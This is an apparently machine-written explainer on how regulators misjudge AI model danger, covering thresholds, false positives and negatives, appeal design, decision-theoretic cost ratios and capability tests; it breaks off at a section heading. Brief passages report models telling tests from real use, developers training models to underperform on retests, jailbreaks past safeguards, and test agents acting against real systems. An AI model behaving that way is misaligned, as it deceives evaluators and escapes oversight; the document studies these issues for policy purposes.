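# Error costs and appeal procedures when a regulator misjudges how dangerous an AI model is

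## What a danger classification decides and how it can be wrong

A danger classification is an official finding that places an artificial intelligence (AI) model in a risk category and so determines whether, when or to whom its developer may release it. Governments have made comparable findings about medicines and weapons technology for decades. The practice is new for AI models and grew out of concern about a small number of very capable systems, especially those that can find and exploit weaknesses in other people's software. Officials can err by holding back a model that is safe enough to release or by allowing the release of one that is not.

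"Dangerous" here refers to what a model can do. Regulators and developers mostly mean three abilities: giving serious help with cyberattacks, giving serious help with biological or chemical weapons, and acting outside human control. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework from the company that makes the Claude models, sets two weapons thresholds. The lower one applies to systems that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The higher one applies to a model that could replace the world-leading specialists, perhaps hundreds of people, whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of that kind. On loss of control, the policy describes systems with wide access to sensitive assets and enough capacity for subterfuge to plausibly commit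 sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the company's definition of a "Critical" cyberattack capability. A model meets this definition if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

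### From test result to restriction

A classification has three steps. Testers measure what the model can do. Someone then compares the result with a threshold (the level of measured capability, computing power or estimated risk at which a restriction applies) and assigns a category. Finally, the restriction for that category applies to the model.

OpenAI went through these steps in public with its model Astra in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, but the testers worried that it might have seen the answers in training. They built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. In separate expert-led trials against a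 hardened browser and operating system, the model found unknown flaws and chained them into working attacks. OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September. By then it had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, and it initially reserved the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers. It released the model broadly on 3 September, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) set out. A danger category therefore does not have to mean a ban, and the harm from a mistaken classification depends on the restriction attached to it.

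*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that most risks vary continuously while thresholds draw discrete boundaries. Two nearly identical models can therefore fall on opposite sides of a threshold, and any threshold will misclassify some models. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), most thresholds are also based on capability as a proxy for risk, not on estimates of how likely and how severe the harm would be. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that thresholds for misuse should start from expected harm and account for how the developer releases the model, though it concedes that data on biological risk are scarce.

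Many danger ratings are based on inconclusive evidence. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that multiple companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) noted in February that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had reached one of its thresholds, for AI that automates AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. In such cases the outcome depends on the burden of proof, the rule for which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. If the developer must show safety, models in doubt are restricted, including some harmless ones, whereas they are released if the regulator must show danger.

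### Who classifies today

Developers rate their own models under frameworks they write themselves. These ratings are not official findings, and one developer, Anthropic, says third parties would ideally judge whether a developer's safety arguments are adequate.

Under EU law, the European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model has the capabilities that mark it as a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers may contest this presumption on the basis of the model's actual capabilities (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

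US agencies run a formally voluntary review of AI models. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), has the Director of the National Security Agency determine which models count as "covered frontier models" and disclaims any licensing power. But OpenAI limited a release that same month at the administration's request, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critique from the advocacy group Center for American Progress, calls the arrangement voluntary in name only.

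### Four things that can be misjudged

When a developer and a regulator disagree about whether a model is too dangerous, they may be disagreeing about its raw capability, the strength of its safeguards, its marginal risk or the legal category it falls in. The regulator can be right about one of these and wrong about the others.

Raw capability is what a model can do with no restrictions. Suppose a regulator clears a model after it fails a set of hacking exercises in an ordinary chat window. A hobbyist then connects the same model to standard hacking software and lets it retry all night, and it breaks into a system. Ferren and Nguyen warn in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* that a model that looks unremarkable in isolated testing could become a potent tool inside a larger automated system. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities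 could go undetected before release, according to Bengio and colleagues. Regulators can also overestimate a model's capability, for example when it has already seen the test answers.

Safeguards are measures such as refusal training, filters and monitoring that limit what users can get from a capable model. Officials might watch someone use a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, to extract instructions for attacking a hospital's network. They might then restrict the model, only to learn that the jailbreak works on just one outdated piece of software and that the developer had blocked it the day before. A more capable model can also be better guarded. OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, against 59% for the earlier and less capable GPT-5.6 Sol. A rating based on capability alone would miss that improvement. Treating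 a 91.5% refusal rate as proof of safety would be just as wrong, since an attacker can keep trying. The difference between capability and safeguards has already mattered in practice. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a commentary in Transformer, reports that the American order of June 2026 that took an Anthropic model out of use apparently followed a jailbreak report.

Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to what people can already do with other models and tools. If a regulator withholds a model because it finds flaws in banking software, but a model that anyone can download finds nearly as many, the decision denies banks a tool for checking their own systems while hindering attackers almost not at all. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* defines marginal risk as a difference from a chosen baseline and notes that developers choose different ones. A model may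 add a great deal to what an unaided person can do but very little to what last month's competitor offers. If every developer measures against the latest rival, small increases in danger can add up to a large one without any single model crossing a threshold. The baseline also changes after the decision. Ferren and Nguyen expect other models to replicate the most advanced cyber capabilities soon, and report that researchers have already used openly available systems to reproduce some of the reasoning involved.

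The legal category is the class of models that a statute or order covers. If a law applies above a certain amount of training computation, a company that counts only its final training run and a regulator that also counts the preliminary runs can classify the same model differently, even when they agree on what it can do. Jurisdictions also set different thresholds. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) compares the European figure of 10²⁵ operations with the 10²⁶ that California, New York and Illinois use, so a model between the two exceeds the threshold in Europe but not in those states. Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and the European Commission accepts that some models below its threshold may also pose systemic risks.

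A classification defined in words can be vaguer than one defined by numbers. The unpublished US framework of August 2026 covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it defines neither phrase clearly. Sometimes no category fits. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the US Commerce Department in May 2025 rescinded the rule that would have created an export-control category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

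### The two errors and who bears them

A false positive is a safe enough model that officials wrongly classify as too dangerous and restrict. A false negative is a model that is too dangerous but that officials classify as safe enough and allow to be released. ("Positive" means that the check found danger, much as a positive medical test means that the test found a disease.) *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) applies the same terms to the thresholds that trigger safety audits, and notes that people differ in which error they will tolerate.

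A false positive, where a regulator overestimates a model's danger, first harms the developer, which loses sales and time. Its users lose a tool, possibly in the middle of a project if the restriction comes after release. Cyber defenders, who look for flaws in order to fix them, lose the same ability that officials want to keep from attackers. Milder restrictions can hinder defenders too. OpenAI acknowledges that its extra checks on Astra can slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security. A competitor may gain the restricted company's customers, but it may also hold back its own next model because it doesn't know whether that model will be restricted too.

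A false negative mainly harms the public. If attackers use the model to shut down a hospital, the patients suffer even though they had no part in the decision to release it and may never have used it. The developer may face lawsuits or damage to its reputation, but it also earned revenue from the model in the meantime.

Ferren and Nguyen observe that too narrow a definition lets dangerous capabilities ship without evaluation, while too broad a one exhausts the few people able to evaluate them. An overly cautious agency may therefore miss a dangerous model because its experts are busy with harmless ones. Models can also be released without being classified. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises this possibility for voluntary review, which a major developer may decline to join.

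Both errors are hard to detect. A dangerous model on general release looks like a safe one until somebody uses it to do harm. Three months without reported harm could mean that the model is safe, that attackers have not yet worked out how to use it, or that they have and nobody has noticed. Even after an attack, investigators have to show that the attackers used that model rather than one of several others available to them.

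A false positive may never be proved, because the proof would have to come from a release that did not happen. Suppose officials lift the restriction after two months and nothing goes wrong. The developer will say the model was safe all along. The officials will answer that the delay gave the developer time to strengthen its safeguards and software companies time to fix flaws in their products, and they may be right. A similar model released elsewhere without incident is better evidence, though its safeguards and users will differ. Bengio and colleagues call this problem an "evidence dilemma", because acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

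### Routes of correction

A classification is an error in this sense if it is wrong about the model, however carefully the official weighed the evidence available at the time. A careless decision can also be correct. Procedures for correcting a classification differ partly in whether they examine its accuracy or the official's conduct.

| Route | Who decides | What the route involves |
|---|---|---|
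| Reconsideration | The body that made the decision | A fresh look at the decision, including the facts |
| Administrative appeal | A higher official or a separate panel within government | Review of the decision, often of the facts as well as the law |
| Judicial review | A court | Usually whether the decision was lawful and reasoned, not whether it was scientifically right |
| Expiry | Nobody, unless officials choose to renew | The restriction lapses on a set date |
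| Reopening on new evidence | Usually the original body | Whether facts that have since emerged change the answer |

Reconsideration is probably the quickest option, and the people doing it understand the tests, but they are reviewing their own decision. A court is independent but can't test the model itself, so judicial review is far better suited to correcting a mistake about the legal category than a mistake about capability. An administrative appeal can combine independence with expertise if the panel includes people who can interpret the test results and took no part in the original decision.

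An end date on a restriction forces officials to make their case again, rather than leaving the developer to persuade someone to lift it. This is useful for marginal risk, which shrinks as competitors catch up. Reopening a decision when new evidence appears suits judgments about safeguards, since a developer may fix a jailbreak within days of learning about it. But the rules may limit such requests. Under *Article 52* of the EU's AI Act, a developer must have new reasons and wait at least six months before asking the European Commission to reassess a designated model.

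Delay matters because models age quickly, and a developer that wins its case after a year may find that its model is obsolete. A stay, an order that suspends a restriction while a challenge to it is heard, avoids that delay, but it puts a dangerous model into use if the restriction was right. A developer also needs to know the reasons for a decision to challenge it. The benchmark used in the American review is classified, and Breaking Defense (2026) noted that developers might not learn how officials assessed their models.

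Most of these routes serve the developer, so they mainly correct false positives. A company has no reason to appeal when officials clear its model, and members of the public seldom know enough to do so. That largely leaves the regulator to correct false negatives, and it must be willing to reopen its own decisions. A correction can come too late for a model whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies.

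## Decision theory: how the cost of each error sets the threshold

A regulator rarely knows for certain whether a model is dangerous, so it has to decide how probable danger must be before it restricts the model. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, sets this threshold by comparing the expected cost of each mistake, which is the cost of the mistake multiplied by the chance of making it.

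Let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that a model is dangerous. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. Restricting the model is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and releasing it is a mistake with probability p. Restriction has the lower expected cost when

p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If the two errors cost the same, the regulator should restrict a model once it is more than 50% sure the model is dangerous. If a wrongful release costs ten times as much as a wrongful restriction, that threshold falls to 1/11, or about 9%, and if it costs 99 times as much, the threshold falls to 1%. If a wrongful restriction costs three times as much as a wrongful release, the threshold rises to 75%.

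The legal economist Louis Kaplow derived this rule for decisions about future conduct, such as licensing, zoning, merger control and drug approval. In *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules* (2013), he contrasts it with the usual standard in American civil courts, under which a claim need only be more likely than not. Using that standard amounts to assuming that both errors do equal harm. Kaplow thinks the harms often differ by orders of magnitude, in either direction, and suggests that it may be right to refuse a nuclear plant its licence even if the probability of disaster is small.

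C_FP is the benefit people lose when a safe model stays off the market. C_FN is the harm a dangerous model would do, minus the good it would also have done, because even a correct restriction deprives somebody of a useful tool. The threshold depends only on the ratio of these two costs. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, observes that high stakes in criminal trials make both wrongful acquittals and wrongful convictions worse, and that multiplying both sides of a balance by the same factor leaves the balance unchanged. Similarly, a very capable model may do more damage in an attacker's hands and more good in a defender's, so its capability alone is not a reason for the regulator to be stricter.

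### From a test result to a probability

The rule needs a value for p, and a test result does not supply one directly. Suppose a regulator examines 1,000 models, of which 50 are dangerous, so that the base rate is 5%. Its test has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that 90% of dangerous models fail it. The false positive rate is 10%, meaning that 10% of safe models fail it too. (These figures are invented for the arithmetic; the error rates of real AI tests are much less certain.)

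Of the 50 dangerous models, 45 fail the test and 5 pass. Of the 950 safe ones, 95 fail. A regulator that restricts every failing model therefore restricts 140, of which only 45, or 32%, are dangerous. The test is right 90% of the time for both kinds of model, but there are 19 times as many safe models as dangerous ones, so more safe models fail than dangerous ones.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in a form that is easier to reuse. The odds of danger before the test, here 1 to 19, are multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often dangerous models produce this result than safe ones do. For a failed test, the ratio is 90% divided by 10%, or 9, so the odds rise to 9 to 19, a probability of 32%. For a pass, the ratio is one ninth, so the odds drop to 1 to 171, a probability of about 0.6%.

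A 32% chance of danger justifies restriction whenever a false negative costs more than about 2.1 times as much as a false positive, so the 95 wrongly restricted models don't prove that the regulator is far too strict. A 0.6% chance justifies release as long as the cost ratio is below 171. If the ratio is between 2.1 and 171, the regulator should follow the test result. Outside that range the test is useless to the regulator, because no result would change the decision.

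The base rate matters as much as the quality of the test. If only 10 of the 1,000 models were dangerous, the same test would flag 9 of them along with 99 safe ones. A flagged model would then have an 8% chance of being dangerous, and restricting it would make sense only if a false negative cost more than 11 times as much as a false positive. Nobody has a reliable base rate for AI models, because few have gone through official review and the next one may be unlike any of those.

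### When an appeal pays

Suppose every restricted developer gets one retest by an independent laboratory, with the same error rates as the first test, and the regulator frees any model that passes. On average, 85.5 of the 95 restricted safe models pass and 9.5 stay restricted. Of the 45 restricted dangerous models, 4.5 pass, which brings wrongful releases to 9.5 when added to the 5 dangerous models that the first test missed.

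The appeal thus removes 85.5 false positives and adds 4.5 false negatives, so it breaks even when a false negative costs 19 times as much as a false positive. The table gives costs in units of one false positive and adds a third procedure, in which the laboratory retests the models that passed instead of those that failed.

| Procedure | Wrongly restricted | Wrongly released | Cost if a false negative costs 10 | Cost at 19 | Cost at 20 |
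|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test, no appeal | 95 | 5 | 145 | 190 | 195 |
| Retest of restricted models | 9.5 | 9.5 | 104.5 | 190 | 199.5 |
| Retest of cleared models | 180.5 | 0.5 | 185.5 | 190 | 190.5 |

The figure of 19 equals the number of safe models for each dangerous one because a fail followed by a pass returns a model to the base rate. The fail multiplies the odds of danger by 9, and the pass multiplies them by one ninth. A consistent regulator that refuses to release such a model would also refuse to release an untested one. The value of the developers' appeal therefore depends on the default for untested models. If they may go on sale, a model with a split result should be released too. If releasing a dangerous model is so much worse than blocking a safe one that untested models must wait, the developers' appeal does more harm than good, and the regulator should use its retests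 on models it has cleared.

The appeal panel can also use a stricter test than the first one. Suppose the retest misses only 5% of dangerous models but fails 20% of safe ones. The panel then frees 76 safe models and 2.25 dangerous ones, and the break-even ratio rises to about 34. An appeal that was not worthwhile at a ratio of 20 now is, by a comfortable margin. In legal terms, the developer carries a heavier burden of proof on appeal than the regulator did at the start.

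A second appeal is much harder to justify, because 81% of models that have failed twice are dangerous. Another retest at the original error rates would clear 8.6 safe models and 4.1 dangerous ones, which is worthwhile only if a false negative costs less than about 2.1 times as much as a false positive. Developers should not be able to keep retesting until a model passes.

### Repeated errors and the cost of delay

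Two tests of the same model are seldom independent. Both laboratories may use the same public exercises or share the same mistaken idea of how an attacker works. Suppose the retest reproduces the first result half the time. It then frees 42.75 safe models and 2.25 dangerous ones. The break-even ratio is still 19, but the saving from appeals halves. When a false negative costs ten times as much as a false positive, for example, the saving falls from 40.5 units to about 20, or 0.14 units for each of the 140 retests. A retest that costs more than about a seventh of a wrongful restriction is then not worth running.

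Repetition is worse when it affects safe and dangerous models unequally, because it then moves the break-even point. If a safe model scored high the first time because it had seen the answers in training, it will score high again on the same questions. When half the safe models repeat their result in this way but the dangerous ones don't, the break-even ratio falls to 9.5. Coaching has the same effect. A developer that has studied the first test may train its model to do badly on the second without making it any safer. If this doubles the share of dangerous models that pass, the break-even ratio is again 9.5. In both cases, an appeal that was worthwhile at a ratio of 10 no longer is. A retest therefore needs new questions and a different method, even if that makes it slower.

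Delay makes an appeal less worthwhile. Suppose a model earns its value evenly over 300 days, after which a newer one replaces it. A 30-day appeal can then recover only 90% of the cost of a wrongful restriction. If the harm from a wrongful release does not shrink in the meantime, the break-even ratio drops from 19 to about 17. A 150-day appeal lowers it to 9.5. When false negatives cost ten times as much as false positives, the appeal is worth holding only if the panel decides within about 142 days.

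If every developer automatically received a stay, 95 safe models and 45 dangerous ones would be on the market during the appeals. If harm builds up day by day, automatic stays are worthwhile only when a false negative costs less than 2.1 times as much as a false positive. Stays for particular developers are easier to defend. Kaplow notes that courts deciding on a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before a full hearing, weigh the costs to both parties as well as their chances of winning. At a cost ratio of 10, a developer whose model has failed one test would have to lower p, the probability that the model is dangerous, from 32% to below 9%. That would require evidence nearly five times as likely to appear if the model is safe as if it is dangerous. Proof that a reported jailbreak no longer works might be enough if the jailbreak was the only evidence against the model.

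### Do the right developers appeal?

The example has so far assumed that every restricted developer appeals, but the best-known economic theory of appeals depends on only some of them doing so. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argues that losing parties know something about whether the decision against them was wrong. If those with good cases appeal and the others don't, the second tribunal hears only cases where an error is likely. A legal system can then correct mistakes for less than it would cost to make every first decision more accurate. In the example, the regulator would pay for about 100 careful retests instead of 1,000.

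The break-even ratio can change greatly depending on which developers appeal. If all 95 wrongly restricted developers appeal but only half of the 45 rightly restricted ones do, the ratio doubles to 38. If only half of the wrongly restricted developers appeal but all of the rightly restricted ones do, it falls to 9.5.

Shavell's *Reply to a Comment* (1996) restates his condition for perfect sorting, which is that an appeal must cost more than a rightly treated party can expect to gain from it but less than a wrongly treated party can. The state can charge a fee if everyone would otherwise appeal, or pay a subsidy if nobody would.

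For a large AI developer the condition looks unlikely to hold. Suppose that releasing a model is worth $500 million to its developer and that an appeal costs $5 million. A wrongly restricted developer with a 90% chance of success expects to gain $450 million before costs. A rightly restricted one with a 10% chance still expects $50 million, so both appeal. Deterring the rightly restricted developer would take a fee of more than $45 million on top of the cost of the appeal, which would shut out smaller companies. A start-up whose model is worth $4 million would not appeal even without the fee, no matter how clearly wrong the decision was. With a 90% chance of success, it would need a subsidy of at least $1.4 million.

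Developers also know less about the error than Shavell's litigants do. They know their training data and safeguards, but whether a model is too dangerous depends partly on who wants to misuse it and how well the targets can defend themselves, and governments hold much of that intelligence. A developer may therefore sincerely believe in a bad case or abandon a good one. *The Economics of Appeals* (Hylton and Kim, 2026) finds that appeal courts do little to correct errors if the parties are pessimistic enough about their chances, and a company that cannot see the classified test behind a decision has good reason to be pessimistic.

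Appellants' interests also differ from the public's. Shavell (2010), in *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, points out that appellants do not pay the other side's costs or the court's, which encourages too many appeals; about three-quarters of American appeals fail. An AI developer would also bear only part of the harm if it won a case it should have lost. In his model, Shavell counts every reversal as a benefit to society because reversals tend to correct errors. In the 1,000-model example, however, one reversal in twenty frees a dangerous model. Reversals are still beneficial on average when a false negative costs 10, but not when it costs 20.

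For weak cases, he proposes a cheap preliminary review. He supposes that a full appeal costs $100,000, that a reversal is worth $250,000, and that a $20,000 review can sort cases into those with a 10% chance of success and those with a 90% chance. Without the review, an appeal is worthwhile only if the initial chance of success is at least 40%. With it, a case is worth reviewing if that chance is at least about 23%, and above about 69% it is better to appeal directly. An AI regulator could copy this by reading a developer's written evidence before booking a laboratory.

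In *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"*, the political scientist Edward Schwartz (1995) argued that this sorting would undermine itself. If only wronged parties appeal, a sensible judge will notice and rule for every appellant, so everyone will start to appeal. He added that honest and dishonest appeals probably cost about the same to bring, so cost can't separate them. Shavell replied that judges should not, and in practice do not, treat the mere fact of an appeal as evidence. Schwartz's objection is weaker where the appeal consists of a new measurement, because the laboratory then has evidence other than the developer's decision to appeal.

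Appeals may also improve first decisions. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, argues that adjudicators who expect a challenge take care to avoid one. Developers would bring nearly all the challenges over AI models, so an official who fears being overruled could avoid that by clearing every model. Fear of being blamed for an attack pushes officials toward restricting models, and nobody can say in advance which fear will be stronger.

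### Where the simple rule breaks down

Kaplow's licensing model assumes that every act is either harmful or benign, that the number of each is fixed, and that a prohibition works perfectly and costs nothing to enforce. These assumptions all fit AI models poorly. Danger comes in degrees, and regulators can choose between a ban, a delay and access for vetted users. A prohibition on one company's model does not stop an attacker from using another's, which lowers C_FN. The strength of the evidence may also be related to the size of the harm. A model that fails a hacking test by a wide margin is probably both more likely to be dangerous and more harmful if it is. Kaplow allows for this by calculating the costs separately for each level of evidence.

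The number of dangerous models isn't fixed, because developers respond to the rule. Kaplow calls such decisions mixed cases and gives the example of drug approval, where the standard determines both which existing drugs reach patients and which new ones companies develop. A low threshold for restriction discourages developers from building dangerous models, but it also discourages them from building safe ones that might fail the test. If better safeguards could earn a release, a low threshold would encourage developers to build those safeguards. The best threshold accounts for these effects as well as the effects on existing models.

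Kaplow also sees a case for demanding stronger evidence where a government might use proceedings against its opponents. But he adds that these cases are hard to identify, and that demanding stronger evidence in every case lets real offenders go. A government could use a danger finding to punish a company it had fallen out with, and this risk belongs in C_FP even though laboratory tests can't measure it.

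### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

The threshold formula assumes that the regulator must make a final choice between release and restriction, but usually it can also wait and learn more. If a false negative costs twice as much as a false positive, releasing all 140 models that failed the first test costs 90 units, and restricting them all permanently costs 95. Holding them for a short time, at 5% of the cost of a permanent restriction, then retesting them and releasing those that pass costs about 23 units.

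The advantage of waiting depends on whether a release can be undone. If the developer runs the model on its own servers and can withdraw it, the regulator could release all 140, retest them in use and pull those that fail. If harm builds up evenly over time, this costs about 22 units, much the same as waiting. If the developer publishes the weights, nobody can withdraw them, and immediate release costs the full 90. The same evidence can therefore justify holding back a downloadable model and releasing a hosted one.

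Economists call this benefit option value, the value of keeping a choice open until one can make it better. It exists only if somebody learns something during the delay, so a pause without a retest loses time and leaves the regulator no better informed. Waiting can also remove options. A small developer may run out of money, and flaws that people would have found with the model stay unrepaired. An interim restriction should therefore come with a planned test and a date, and the regulator should end it once the losses from another round of testing would exceed the losses it could prevent.

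### Precaution and catastrophe

The precautionary principle, another approach to decisions under uncertainty, comes from environmental law. Its weak form holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protection against serious or irreversible harm. The threshold formula is consistent with this, since it can justify restriction at a 9% or even a 1% chance of danger. The strong form forbids an activity until its promoters have shown it to be safe. In the example, this would mean restricting even models that passed the test, which a regulator could justify on cost grounds only if a false negative cost more than 171 times as much as a false positive.

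Critics object that the strong principle gives no guidance when both choices carry risk. Withholding a model that finds software flaws leaves hospitals exposed to attackers who find the same flaws by other means, so a precautionary regulator could use the principle to argue for either releasing or restricting it. Defenders answer that a delay would sacrifice money and some safety, whereas a pandemic weapon could kill millions. They add that the developer would profit from taking the risk, while others would bear most of the loss. This is a good argument for a high cost ratio, but the regulator still has to estimate roughly how high it should be.

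The regulator may be unable to estimate the cost ratio for the very worst outcomes. Suppose a wrongful restriction costs $1 billion. A dangerous model, once released, usually does $5 billion of damage but has a 0.1% chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. Its expected cost is about $15 billion, 15 times the cost of a wrongful restriction, and at that ratio the simple appeal does more good than harm. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.2%, the ratio rises to 25 and the appeal does more harm than good. No test or expert panel can distinguish 0.1% from 0.2% for an event that has never happened.

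The problem gets worse if even larger losses are possible. Adding a $100 trillion catastrophe with a 0.01% chance raises the expected cost by another $10 billion. Each further loss that is ten times larger and ten times less likely adds the same amount, so the total depends on where the analyst stops counting. If the chances fall more slowly than the losses grow, the expected cost has no limit. One response is to act on the formula only if it gives the same decision across the whole range of plausible estimates. Another is to leave catastrophes out of the sum and set a separate limit on their probability.

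Some regulators of dangerous industries already use limits that tighten faster than the loss grows. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite the Dutch nuclear rule, which limits the probability of an accident that kills 10 people to 1 in 100,000 a year. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the limit is 1 in a billion, rather than the 1 in 10 million a proportional rule would allow, because the permitted probability falls with the square of the number of deaths. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety where the harm is more serious and harder to reverse, and accept that this leads to more false positives.

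### Thresholds of risk, capability and computing power

A regulator can't work through the whole calculation for each model, so it needs a threshold it can state in advance. It has to choose whether to base that threshold on how dangerous the model is or on something easier to measure.

Risk thresholds are closest to the theory. They limit the likelihood and severity of harm, such as a rule that a model must not raise the chance of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a stated number of percentage points. In United States aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that prevents a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Koessler and colleagues like risk thresholds because they address the harm itself, put cyber and biological dangers on the same scale, and require companies to decide what they will accept before they see the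 results. But estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, because there is little accident data and a company that wants to release its model has a strong incentive to produce a low estimate.

Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then maps the steps by which a model could lead to harm, works out the capability at which the risk would become too high, and uses that capability as the working threshold. Model tests are far from perfect, but they are less uncertain than risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues criticise companies for considering mostly whether a capability could lead to disaster and neglecting how likely that is, which can make thresholds too strict. They want regulators to eventually set the acceptable level of risk, since the public bears it.

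That level will be hard to agree on. Koessler and colleagues report that the accepted annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion across industries and countries, a 100,000-fold difference. Existing regulation could therefore be used to justify widely different cost ratios.

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is the crudest of the three measures. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends it only as a first filter. Developers can estimate it before training begins, outsiders can check it without seeing trade secrets, and reducing it generally makes the model weaker. It also tracks cost, so a compute threshold spares small companies. The paper's 2024 estimate was about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶. But compute predicts risk only indirectly, because it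 is loosely linked to training performance, which is loosely linked to capability, which is loosely linked to harm. Better algorithms weaken the link between compute and training performance over time, and improvements made after the main training run can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

In the running example, suppose the 1,000 models are those left after a compute filter excluded 9,000 others, 10 of them dangerous. Testing the excluded models too would catch 9 of those 10, but it would also restrict 899 more safe models. Even without counting the 9,000 tests it saves, the filter is therefore worthwhile unless a false negative costs at least about 100 times as much as a false positive.

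Heim and Koessler argue that cruder measures of risk should carry lighter consequences. The threshold formula supports this. If crossing a compute threshold leads only to a notification and a round of tests, a false positive does little harm, so the regulator can set the threshold low. The same threshold would be indefensible if crossing it led to a ban. Heim and Koessler would allow a few precautions, such as stronger security for the model's weights, to start at the compute threshold, provided the developer can drop them once tests show they are unnecessary. The EU's presumption, which developers may contest, follows a similar logic.

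| Threshold | What it measures | Recommended use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Calculations used in training | First filter that leads to notification and tests | Very loose connection to harm |
| Capability | What the model can do in tests | Main trigger for safeguards or restrictions | Ignores who would misuse the model and how likely that is |
| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | Guide for setting capability thresholds, and one input among several to decisions | Unreliable estimates |

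More recent work gives risk greater weight. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes starting from expected harm, which amounts to estimating C_FN directly. This approach faces the same shortage of data that Koessler and colleagues described in 2024.

A classification based on a risk threshold is harder to contest than one based on computing power or capability. An auditor can check a count of computing operations, and a laboratory can repeat a capability test. But no experiment can quickly settle a dispute over estimates of risk, so the side that bears the burden of proof will often lose.

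## Tests of AI models: how reliable the evidence of danger is

Most of the evidence for a danger classification comes from capability tests. These tests do not measure harm directly, so an official who uses a score also relies on assumptions about who would use the model, with what tools and against what defences.

### What the main tests measure

Question sets are the cheapest tests because a computer can mark them. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, has multiple-choice virology questions that include images. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, its September 2026 model, reports a score of 0.58 on this test, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. A regulator who concludes from this score that the model is dangerous has to assume that somebody without training would know what to ask, spot the wrong answers and manage the laboratory work.

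Agent tasks give the model tools and a goal that takes many steps, such as turning a known software flaw into a working attack. They resemble real misuse more closely, but testers still decide what counts as success and can get it wrong. One of Anthropic's automated tasks tests whether a model can design DNA that gets past the screening at gene-synthesis companies. Anthropic warns that the automatic grading may reject designs that would work and accept ones that would not, and it plans to drop the test.

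A simulated network, or cyber range, tests whether a model can link many such steps into a full intrusion. The result indicates real danger only if the simulation resembles a real network, including staff who notice an attack and respond. Realistic tests can also be riskier to run. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents internet access during one cyber test because real attackers would have it, and in a few runs the agents acted against real systems. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and could resume most of its evaluation work only around the start of October.

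In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and rate what they get. The ratings depend heavily on who is on the panel. Two of the chemistry experts who tried Mythos 5.1 thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0 out of 4, the rating for a model that adds nothing to textbooks and simple web searches. Experts may also get more out of a model than an attacker would. Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors into their plans.

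Human uplift trials compare people who have the model with people who do not. They come closest to measuring marginal risk, but only if there is a proper comparison group. In one exercise with Mythos 5.1, five teams of biologists and AI specialists planned a defence against an imaginary crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, which suggests that the model made up for much of the missing expertise. But every team had the model, so the only evidence of what they could have done without it is the participants' opinions. Seven of nine thought the task would have been impossible.

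### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

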